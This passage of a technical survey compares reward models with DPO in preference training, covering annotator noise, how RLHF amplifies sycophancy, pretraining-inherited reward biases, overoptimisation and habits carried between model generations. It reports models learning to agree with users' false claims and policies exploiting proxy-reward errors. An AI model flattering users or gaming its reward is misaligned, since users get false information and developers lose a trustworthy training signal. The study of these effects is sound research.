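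To achieve that error, training has to restrict the reward model to k features, and finding the right ones among 1,000 is generally impractical. For a method that runs efficiently, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most about √((k log d)/n). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies from roughly d² comparisons, or a million in this example. With that many comparisons, the efficient method's error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.008, while DPO's error is about 0.001. The efficient method may do better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it beats DPO.

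Their experiment is more encouraging for ordinary reward models. They trained GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, with no special restriction on features. As the data became scarcer, the separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

Label noise also averages out less when there are fewer comparisons. Nie and colleagues tested how annotator disagreement affects reward models by having three annotators judge each pair in a set of replies for Meta's AI characters. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on test pairs where all three annotators agreed.

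| Training labels | Model that scores one reply | Model that compares two replies |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 66.84% | 67.08% |
| Only pairs with unanimous labels | 70.86% | 72.87% |
| All three labels for every pair | 70.59% | 72.08% |
| One random label for every pair | 70.96% | 72.50% |

Training on one random label per pair worked about as well as training only on pairs with unanimous labels, at a third of the annotation cost. But keeping only unanimous pairs leaves fewer examples, which may have offset the benefit of cleaner labels. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments of how engaging a reply is.

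Agreement mattered more for testing. On test pairs with one random label each, the accuracy of the model that scores one reply rose only from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, because noise in the test labels hid most of the improvement. A developer who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that the training had hardly worked.

DPO also averages over noisy labels, but the GPT-2 experiment suggests it may need more of them, since its implicit reward was worse when comparisons were scarce. Nie and colleagues trained only reward models on these labels. A more direct test would be to run DPO on the same sets of labels and ask people to judge the resulting policies.

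### Fresh responses, the scorer and the loss

A system with a reward model may beat offline DPO because the policy trains on fresh responses, because a separate scorer rates them more accurately, or because a different loss makes better use of the ratings. The comparisons below differ in which of these factors they change.

| Comparison | Fresh responses | Separate scorer | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
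| Swamy and colleagues: offline against online DPO | Changes | Changes | Same | Online wins by 10–12 points |
| Swamy and colleagues: DPO's implicit reward against a reward model, for choosing among summaries | Same | Changes | Not involved in the choice | Reward model chooses better |
| Nie and colleagues: online DPO against GRPO | Same | Same | Changes | GRPO raises engagement breadth by 1.52% |

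Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so GRPO makes the first much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the last much less likely. An online DPO method that uses only the best and worst responses would ignore the other two. Nie and colleagues think this explains why GRPO did better in their live test, where both versions started from the same model and used the same data. Both also used reward-model scores, so the 1.52% gain is evidence about the choice of loss and doesn't show whether using a reward model helps.

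The same team also found that training on prompts from the latest model's conversations, rather than from those of earlier versions, raised engagement breadth by 1.6%, about as much as changing the loss did, and engagement depth by 10.6%. In both cases the model wrote new responses during training, so the gain came from the more recent prompts.

The best evidence for a separate reward model comes from an experiment by Swamy and colleagues. They had a DPO-trained policy write several summaries and used its own implicit reward to pick the best one, which improved the win rate. Some of the benefit of fresh responses is therefore available without a separate reward model. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons picked even better summaries. But the experiment only selected among finished summaries and didn't train a policy against either reward.

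A reward model adds no human judgments, but it can make better use of a limited set of them, especially when it scores the policy's current responses. To measure how much the reward model contributes to training, a researcher could collect human comparisons of a policy's current responses and split them in half. The researcher would run DPO directly on one half and use the other to train a reward model, which would then label the same number of new responses for DPO.

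## How trainers' biases enter the trained model

Reward models and DPO both generalise from people's judgments, so either can spread a mistake that people make consistently. Sycophancy is a clear example. If annotators tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, training will make agreement more likely, including agreement with false claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this bias mathematically from the annotators' choices to the reward and then to the policy.

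### How a 62% majority becomes 98% agreement

Suppose a user's message contains a false claim, and the starting model always either agrees or corrects the user, each half the time. Of the annotators, 62% prefer the agreeing reply. As in the earlier example, the reward model then scores the agreeing reply about 0.5 higher, and the best policy multiplies the starting odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/β). The policy therefore agrees 62% of the time with β at 1, 73% with β at 0.5 and 98% with β at 0.125.

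With β at 0.125, the policy almost never corrects the user, although 38% of the annotators wanted it to. The reward model predicts the annotators' choices perfectly in this example, so the optimisation causes all of the amplification.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any number of possible replies. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the KL coefficient (they use the symbol for its inverse), the change in the rate of agreement is exactly

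$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(A=1) - \Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive when exp(r/β) is larger on average for agreeing replies than for the others. In the example with β at 1, exp(r/β) is 1.65 for one reply and 1 for the other, so the covariance is 0.162 and the average in the denominator is 1.32. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.122, which is the rise from 50% to 62.2%.

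When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, the formula reduces to a simpler test. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting ones:

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,r \mid A=1\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,r \mid A=0\,] > 0$$

This is the mean-gap condition. The rate of agreement rises by roughly p(1 − p)Δ/β, where p is the starting model's rate and Δ is the gap. For the example with β at 1, this gives a rise of 12.5 percentage points, close to the true 12.2. With β at 0.125, it gives a rise of 100 percentage points, which is impossible from a starting rate of 50%, so the approximation is only useful for weak optimisation.

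Stronger optimisation (a lower β) can reverse the direction of the change, because exp(r/β) then gives the highest-scoring replies much more weight. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth is especially charming and scores 3. The agreeing replies have the lower average, 0.3. With β at 5, the rate of agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49.5%, but with β at 1 it rises to 64%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

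Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify if the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user says, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger (lower β). If the starting model agrees with the false claim only 2% of the time, a reward gap of 0.5 raises the rate to about 3% when β is 1, but to about 53% when β is 0.125.

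Selecting the best of several replies has a similar effect, and Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for it. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time, at least one of four replies will agree in 94% of cases, and a reward model that scores agreement higher will always select one that does. Because selection depends only on the order of the scores, the result would be the same if only 51 annotators in 100 had preferred the agreeing reply.

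### Which labels create the bias

In this theory, the gap between agreeing and correcting replies comes from comparisons between one reply of each kind. Shapira and colleagues summarise the annotators' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds in those comparisons:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here y₁ is an agreeing reply, y₀ is a correcting one, and P is the share of people who prefer y₁. A 62–38 split contributes 0.49, an even split 0, and a 38–62 split −0.49. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the mean gap. The developer can then tell from the labels alone whether weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

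A majority for agreement isn't always enough to make B positive. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing reply in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because that reply is dangerous. Agreement gets 54% of the votes on average, yet B is −0.09 because the one overwhelming rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. B can also differ in sign from the mean gap when the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences badly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if B is large enough compared with the model's average error.

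The bias favours agreement with the user, whichever side of an argument the user takes. A developer can therefore collect equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a political debate and still teach the policy to agree with users on both sides.

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's misconception and choose the reply they believe. This second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators. If so, the problem would affect distributed feedback from chatbot users and feedback from Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who judged replies in their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture, but a researcher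 could do so by asking users and independent annotators to judge the same pairs of replies and comparing the values of B.

This bias remains without a reward model. In the two-reply example, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward for agreeing exceeds that for the other reply by log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. The reward model learns the same difference, so ideal DPO also gives agreement rates of 62%, 73% and 98%. A policy trained on raw reactions without a KL penalty could go further, because if agreement earns more praise on average, the policy maximises its reward by agreeing every time.

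### How often public reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used questions from an existing test of sycophancy, which draws on collections of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are unsure. In others, the user doubts the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first.

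The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Whether training increases sycophancy overall depends on how large the score differences are, as well as how often the agreeing replies score higher.

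The researchers then took replies from a different language model and used a reward model to select the best one. Selecting from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the gap was positive and reduced it where the gap was negative. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change, since the researchers had measured the gap on another model's replies. They also found that a policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting model, but they compared only one pair of models.

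The 30–40% figure is less certain. Instructions to support the user probably produce more encouraging replies with fewer caveats, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for that tone. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment strength. Some prompts also had no false claim to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models than these.

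### Errors that a reward model adds

The reward model in the two-reply example fitted its labels perfectly, but real ones often don't. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a public reward model with 435 million parameters before and after it trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. It scored the preferred reply higher on 57% of the 160,800 pairs before this training and on 74% afterwards. On the other 26%, the trained model favoured the reply that people had rejected. This included 18% of all pairs that it had also got wrong before training and 8% that it had got right. The paper's abstract links the 26% to pairs where another language model disagreed with the human labels, but the figure is a share of all pairs in the dataset.

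Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' errors. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to label each reply as helpful or unhelpful and harmless or harmful, and in 73% of pairs its labels didn't favour either reply. They also read pairs themselves and found the replies in many of them hard to tell apart. Where GPT-4 Turbo did favour one reply, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The annotators may have labelled some pairs carelessly, or the two models may share a bias that the annotators didn't have.

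Another test shows that tone affected the scores. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. It was more likely to switch to the wrong reply when the preferred reply became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

A reward model also starts with preferences that no annotator supplied, because it begins as a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the rankings using psychologists' lists of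 words about *agency* (individual achievement and freedom) and *communion* (relationships with others).

The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma reward models did. On average, the ten highest-ranked answers from a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama reward model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

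Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on both, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, but in the run they followed closely it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma reward models close together, and those built on Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. A large gap also remained between two public reward models that had each trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

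It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers to broad questions, which are weak evidence of how a reward model will judge advice or computer code, though they cite earlier work that found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. They also tested only a few kinds of value, so other inherited differences could be larger or smaller.

Pretraining also affects DPO, because the policy starts as a pretrained model. But an inherited preference has a different effect in a reward model than in the policy, because the formula for the best policy divides the reward by β and leaves the starting model's probabilities unscaled. If a reward model prefers one of two answers by 0.1 purely because of its pretraining, and the starting policy has no preference, the trained policy chooses that answer 52% of the time with β at 1 and 69% of the time with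 β at 0.125. DPO has no separate reward model whose inherited preferences can be amplified this way, although the policy's pretraining still affects how it generalises from the labels. A developer who builds the reward model and the policy on different base models brings in the values of both.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting sycophancy by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false claim:

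$$r_{\mathrm{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,e^{r/\beta} \mid A=1\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,e^{r/\beta} \mid A=0\,]}\right\}$$

This is the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. In the two-reply example, λ is 0.5 at every β, and the rate of agreement returns to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that meet this requirement, their penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced, so it changes the rest of the training as little as possible. The penalty leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

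Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ for all prompts that contain a false claim. This prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, but it may still increase on some prompts. Either version needs a detector that recognises false claims and agreement with them. Agreement can be implicit, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score made best-of-several selection less sycophantic.

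A bias is easier to correct when the fault is obvious. Meta's AI characters often answered Hindi messages in English or added unrequested English translations. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected extra preference pairs to correct it, and built datasets for fine-tuning and DPO from failures in real conversations. On a hard test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and added translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. The team made several changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from correcting the reward model.

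Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a correction can achieve its aim and still make a model worse. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a public reward model and subtracted points for every token in a reply. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels. The table compares the average results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

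| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of replies in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Training without the length penalty left stated confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both the overconfidence and the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain the overconfidence by the fact that caveats add words, so a penalty on length discourages them. Accuracy may have fallen for a different reason, because shorter replies leave less room to work towards the right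 answer.

They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test replies can reliably detect this problem. Their proof describes four starting models that use the same reward model, correction and test set. The correction improves the first model without side effects, improves the second but strengthens another bias, only strengthens another bias in the third, and removes something useful from the fourth. The test results are identical in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test reply, because the test set doesn't show which replies each model will learn to write.

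Developers can tell these cases apart by comparing the replies of policies trained with and without the correction. They have to measure the true quality of the replies and any other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 publications on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported all of this evidence. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of those five, the researchers' own tests showed the drop.

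One of those tests concerned a published method for removing length bias. Across five reward models, the method cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled the replies to all prompts. When they compared replies to the same prompt, they found an overcorrection that the pooled average had hidden. Four of the five models now favoured shorter replies, and in three the correlation was stronger than the original one.

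The agreement penalty could cause a similar problem, since length and sycophancy are related. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length might therefore encourage sycophancy, and penalizing agreement might encourage longer replies. In the Llama experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly under the length penalty.

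Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction on at least two starting models, either through a short training run or by selecting the best of several replies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Even a thorough test can only rule out changes in the features it measures. Their analysis also covers DPO, where a developer can apply a correction to the implicit reward.

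### Whose bias enters, and how to find it

Whether annotators or users give the feedback determines whose preferences enter the policy. A reward model adds its own errors, but the developer can test it before training the policy.

| Training method | Whose preferences enter | What else can tilt the signal | What a developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on annotators' pairs | Annotators, and the developers who wrote their guidelines | The policy's pretraining | The pairs before training, the implicit reward afterwards |
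| Reward model of annotators | The same people | The pretraining of both models, and the reward model's errors | The pairs, then the reward model, before the policy trains |
| A rule applied to user reactions | Users who react | Flaws in the rule | The rule, and how often each kind of reply earns a reaction |
| User signal model | Users who react | The pretraining of both models, and errors in predicting reactions | The reactions, then the user signal model |

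Preference pairs are the easiest of these to inspect. Nie and colleagues measure how often a feature, such as a certain number of emojis or the phrase "I feel like", appears in preferred and rejected replies. They treat a large difference as a warning that training may exaggerate the feature, and they check the policy's replies again after each stage of training. A developer could look for sycophancy by counting the votes in comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. With about 135 independent judgments, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a 62–38 split.

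A reward model allows further tests, because it can score replies that no annotator has compared. Shapira and colleagues used this ability to score 128 replies to each prompt, and Christian and colleagues used it to score whole vocabularies. Developers can test DPO's implicit reward similarly, but only after the policy has been trained. Christian and colleagues used a version of this calculation to compare the original Llama and Gemma models, treating the difference between their probabilities as a reward. This reward favoured "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma in all 21 pairings of different sizes.

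Biases are harder to measure in user reactions than in annotators' labels, because nobody compares two replies to the same message, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. Agreeing replies may get more hearts, but the topic and mood of a conversation also affect reactions. A randomised trial could separate these effects, though it would mean deliberately agreeing with some users' mistakes. Developers also have fewer ways to correct biases in user reactions. If annotators favour flattery, a developer can rewrite their guidelines and pay for new labels, but a developer can only filter users' reactions, give them less weight or add another reward.

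Some biases might be invisible even in carefully collected pairs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful or distressing work gradually changes what annotators prefer, though they don't claim that this has affected any particular model. Suppose rested annotators split evenly between a comforting reply and a more measured one, while annotators under strain choose the comforting reply 70% of the time. If half the labels come from people under strain, the comforting reply wins 60% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure that 60% more precisely. Checking whether annotators agree wouldn't expose the problem either, because people who share working conditions may shift together.

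Datasets rarely record an annotator's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content rather than those who rank chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing public models' replies for a particular emotional style, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this style can be measured reliably. Even if it can, it might not come from the annotators' state. A more direct test would compare the same annotators' judgments of comparable pairs of replies when they are rested and after hours of distressing work.

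## How reward models and human feedback change over time

A reward model that predicts annotators' choices well today may be a poor guide to them in six months, even though nothing inside it has changed. Four different processes can cause this:

- *The policy produces unfamiliar responses.* Training leads it to write kinds of response that were missing from the reward model's data.
- *People's standards change.* Annotators or users come to prefer different responses, or a developer rewrites the guidelines.
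- *Errors pass from one model to the next.* A model picks up a habit from a faulty reward, and developers train its successor on text that the first model wrote.
- *The model changes its judges.* People who use a model for a long time may come to want what it gives them.

New human judgments of the policy's current responses help when the responses or the standards for judging them have changed. They can still miss a habit the policy has inherited, and if the model has changed what people want, they will reflect the new preferences.

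### How one reward model aged

Nie and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the reward models behind Meta's AI characters. They collected annotators' comparisons in batches from September to December 2024, and after each batch they trained a new reward model on all the data so far. They tested every reward model on every batch. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that annotators preferred in *static* comparisons, where annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation.

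| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The team also collected *interactive* comparisons, in which annotators chatted with a character and judged each reply as it came. On these, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, about the same as guessing. Retraining restored accuracy each time. The December model, for example, scored 66.9% on December's batch.

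The size of these drops in accuracy is probably misleading, because each reward model had trained on the batch where it scored well. Nie and colleagues don't state whether they held back part of each batch for testing. In their experiment on annotator agreement, reward models reached only about 60% accuracy on held-out pairs with one label each. That experiment used different data, but it suggests that 57% on a new batch may be closer to normal performance than 72.5% on a batch the model had trained on.

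Annotators' tastes also don't seem to have shifted steadily in one direction. If they had, the September model should have done worse on December's batch than on October's, but it did equally well on both. The December model scored slightly higher on September's batch than the September model had. It would have been hard for one model to fit both batches if annotators had reversed their preferences, unless it could infer the period from the conversations. Nie and colleagues kept the guidelines largely constant and think that each batch captured different patterns of preference.

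Still, the test can't separate changed preferences from changed responses. Between batches, Meta released new versions of the model and users started new kinds of conversation, so December's annotators were judging different replies. Meta could separate the two effects by asking its current annotators to judge a sample of September's pairs again. If the new labels matched the old ones as often as two annotators normally agree, the change in responses would explain the fall in accuracy. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a ten-point drop in agreement.

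### Higher scores, worse responses

A reward model can become less accurate for a policy as the policy trains, even if nobody's preferences change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* reward model, in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the scores it received from both the proxy and the gold model.

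The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score R well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first formula applies to generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and the second to reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of n gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25, which are invented values. The best of four responses then improves the gold score by 0.64, and the best of 148 improves it by 1.0, the peak. The best of 60,000 improves it by only 0.66, because almost all the extra searching has gone into finding the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using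 results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested selection from 60,000.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from ordinary noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, a policy that seeks high proxy scores will partly be selecting lucky errors. When both quantities follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy score brings an average gain in gold score of

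$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error's variance is a third of the gold score's, the gain is 0.75 points. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause. The usual explanation is that the policy produces responses unlike any in the reward model's data, and the reward model's errors on these responses are larger and more systematic.

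Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A stronger KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Version 12 of Meta's character model seems to be a case of overoptimisation in a live product. Nie and colleagues calculated how often the reward model scored each new version's replies above the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that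 version 12 had overfitted to the kind of user traffic its reward model was trained on.

Meta's team now tries to keep the win rate below 65% and treats a wide gap between the two kinds of prompt as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. The limit is a rule of thumb based mostly on one failure, but it is easy to check. Version 12 had also used far more emojis than most versions, so the team changed its annotation guidelines as well as its mix of data. Because the new guidelines deliberately changed the annotators' standards, older labels no longer fully match what Meta asks for.

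### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct training doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and the SLiC method described earlier to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the winner and the loser grows, whereas IPO's loss rises again once the margin passes a fixed value. GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries.

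With all three methods, moving further from the starting model first improved the summaries and then made them worse. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best only a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO.

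Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that constrains the policy too little. Many policies fit the same pairs equally well but differ on responses outside those pairs. In the earlier three-answer example, one training step on A and B also made C more likely, although nobody had judged C. A long run on a fixed dataset produces many such side effects, and the stored labels cannot correct them.

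Developers can't rely on the implicit reward to decide when to stop training. Among models of the same size, its accuracy at picking the preferred summary was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's summaries. Someone has to judge the policy's current output, whether or not training used a reward model.

### What repeated retraining fixes

The natural remedy is to collect judgments of the new responses and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of this, with a reward model of 7 billion parameters as the judge. Each round had three steps:

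1. The current policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some experiments.
3. PPO trained the policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β was 0.0001).

The researchers varied what they carried over from one round to the next and repeated most versions with eight random seeds.

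| What carries over | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| Reward models | The latest, an average of all their scores, or an average of their parameters | Little difference with the small reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the last policy, or blend the two | Restarting |

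Retraining largely prevented the first round's collapse, in which the judge's average score became negative once the policy moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive scores at that distance. The reward models also agreed with the judge more closely in each round. However, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every combination the researchers tried.

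A better reward model didn't fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When the researchers continued training from the last policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had made its responses less varied, so PPO had few good alternatives to reinforce. Blending worked better on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A developer who discovers overoptimisation may therefore need to go back to an earlier model.

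Prompts go out of date, as human judgments do. In the live test described earlier, Nie and colleagues got higher engagement by training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, so a developer who updates the labels but keeps the old prompts may miss much of the benefit of retraining.

The judge's preferences stayed the same throughout the four-round experiment, so the only drawback of keeping all the old comparisons was the extra computing time. With human judges, some old comparisons may have become wrong.

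### A habit that outlived its reward

Retraining can also pass on an error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, some users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but a larger rise came with GPT-5.4.

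Most mentions of "goblin" came from one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality with instructions to be playful. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then audited its reinforcement learning and compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

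That reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by almost the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI describes a loop that would spread the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain creature words.
3. The policy learns to produce these words more often.
4. OpenAI uses some of the policy's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
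5. The model trained on those examples produces the words even more readily.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5. A search of that model's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its programming tool.

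This is good evidence that a reward's effects can outlast the reward, but OpenAI didn't retrain a model without the faulty reward to measure how much of the habit it caused. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward was learned from human preferences. It might have been a language model applying written criteria. So the case shows that an error can pass from one model to another, but not that a reward model of human judgments introduced it.

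Ordinary human feedback could easily miss a fault like this because it is visible only across thousands of conversations. A goblin in one answer is harmless, and perhaps charming, so an annotator comparing two replies has no reason to reject it. Besides the automatic counts described earlier, Nie and colleagues ask their annotators whether a reply relies on a recurring phrase. At one point, 4.14% of their model's replies contained "OMG". A program that removed repeated phrases from the training data and prompts reduced such phrases in live conversations by 60%.

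The prompts matter because they contain earlier replies, and a policy tends to copy their style. Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Removing the bias from the reward therefore wasn't enough to remove it from the policy. They attribute the rise to emojis in the conversation history, though emojis may also have accompanied a cheerful tone that the reward model still favoured.

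These loops can also occur without a reward model. A developer who trains with DPO and reuses an old model's replies as preferred responses can pass that model's tendencies on to the new one.

### Giving old judgments less weight

When people's preferences have changed, a stored dataset contains contradictory labels, and ordinary training treats the contradiction as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO that gives less weight to older pairs:

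$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(m_i)$$

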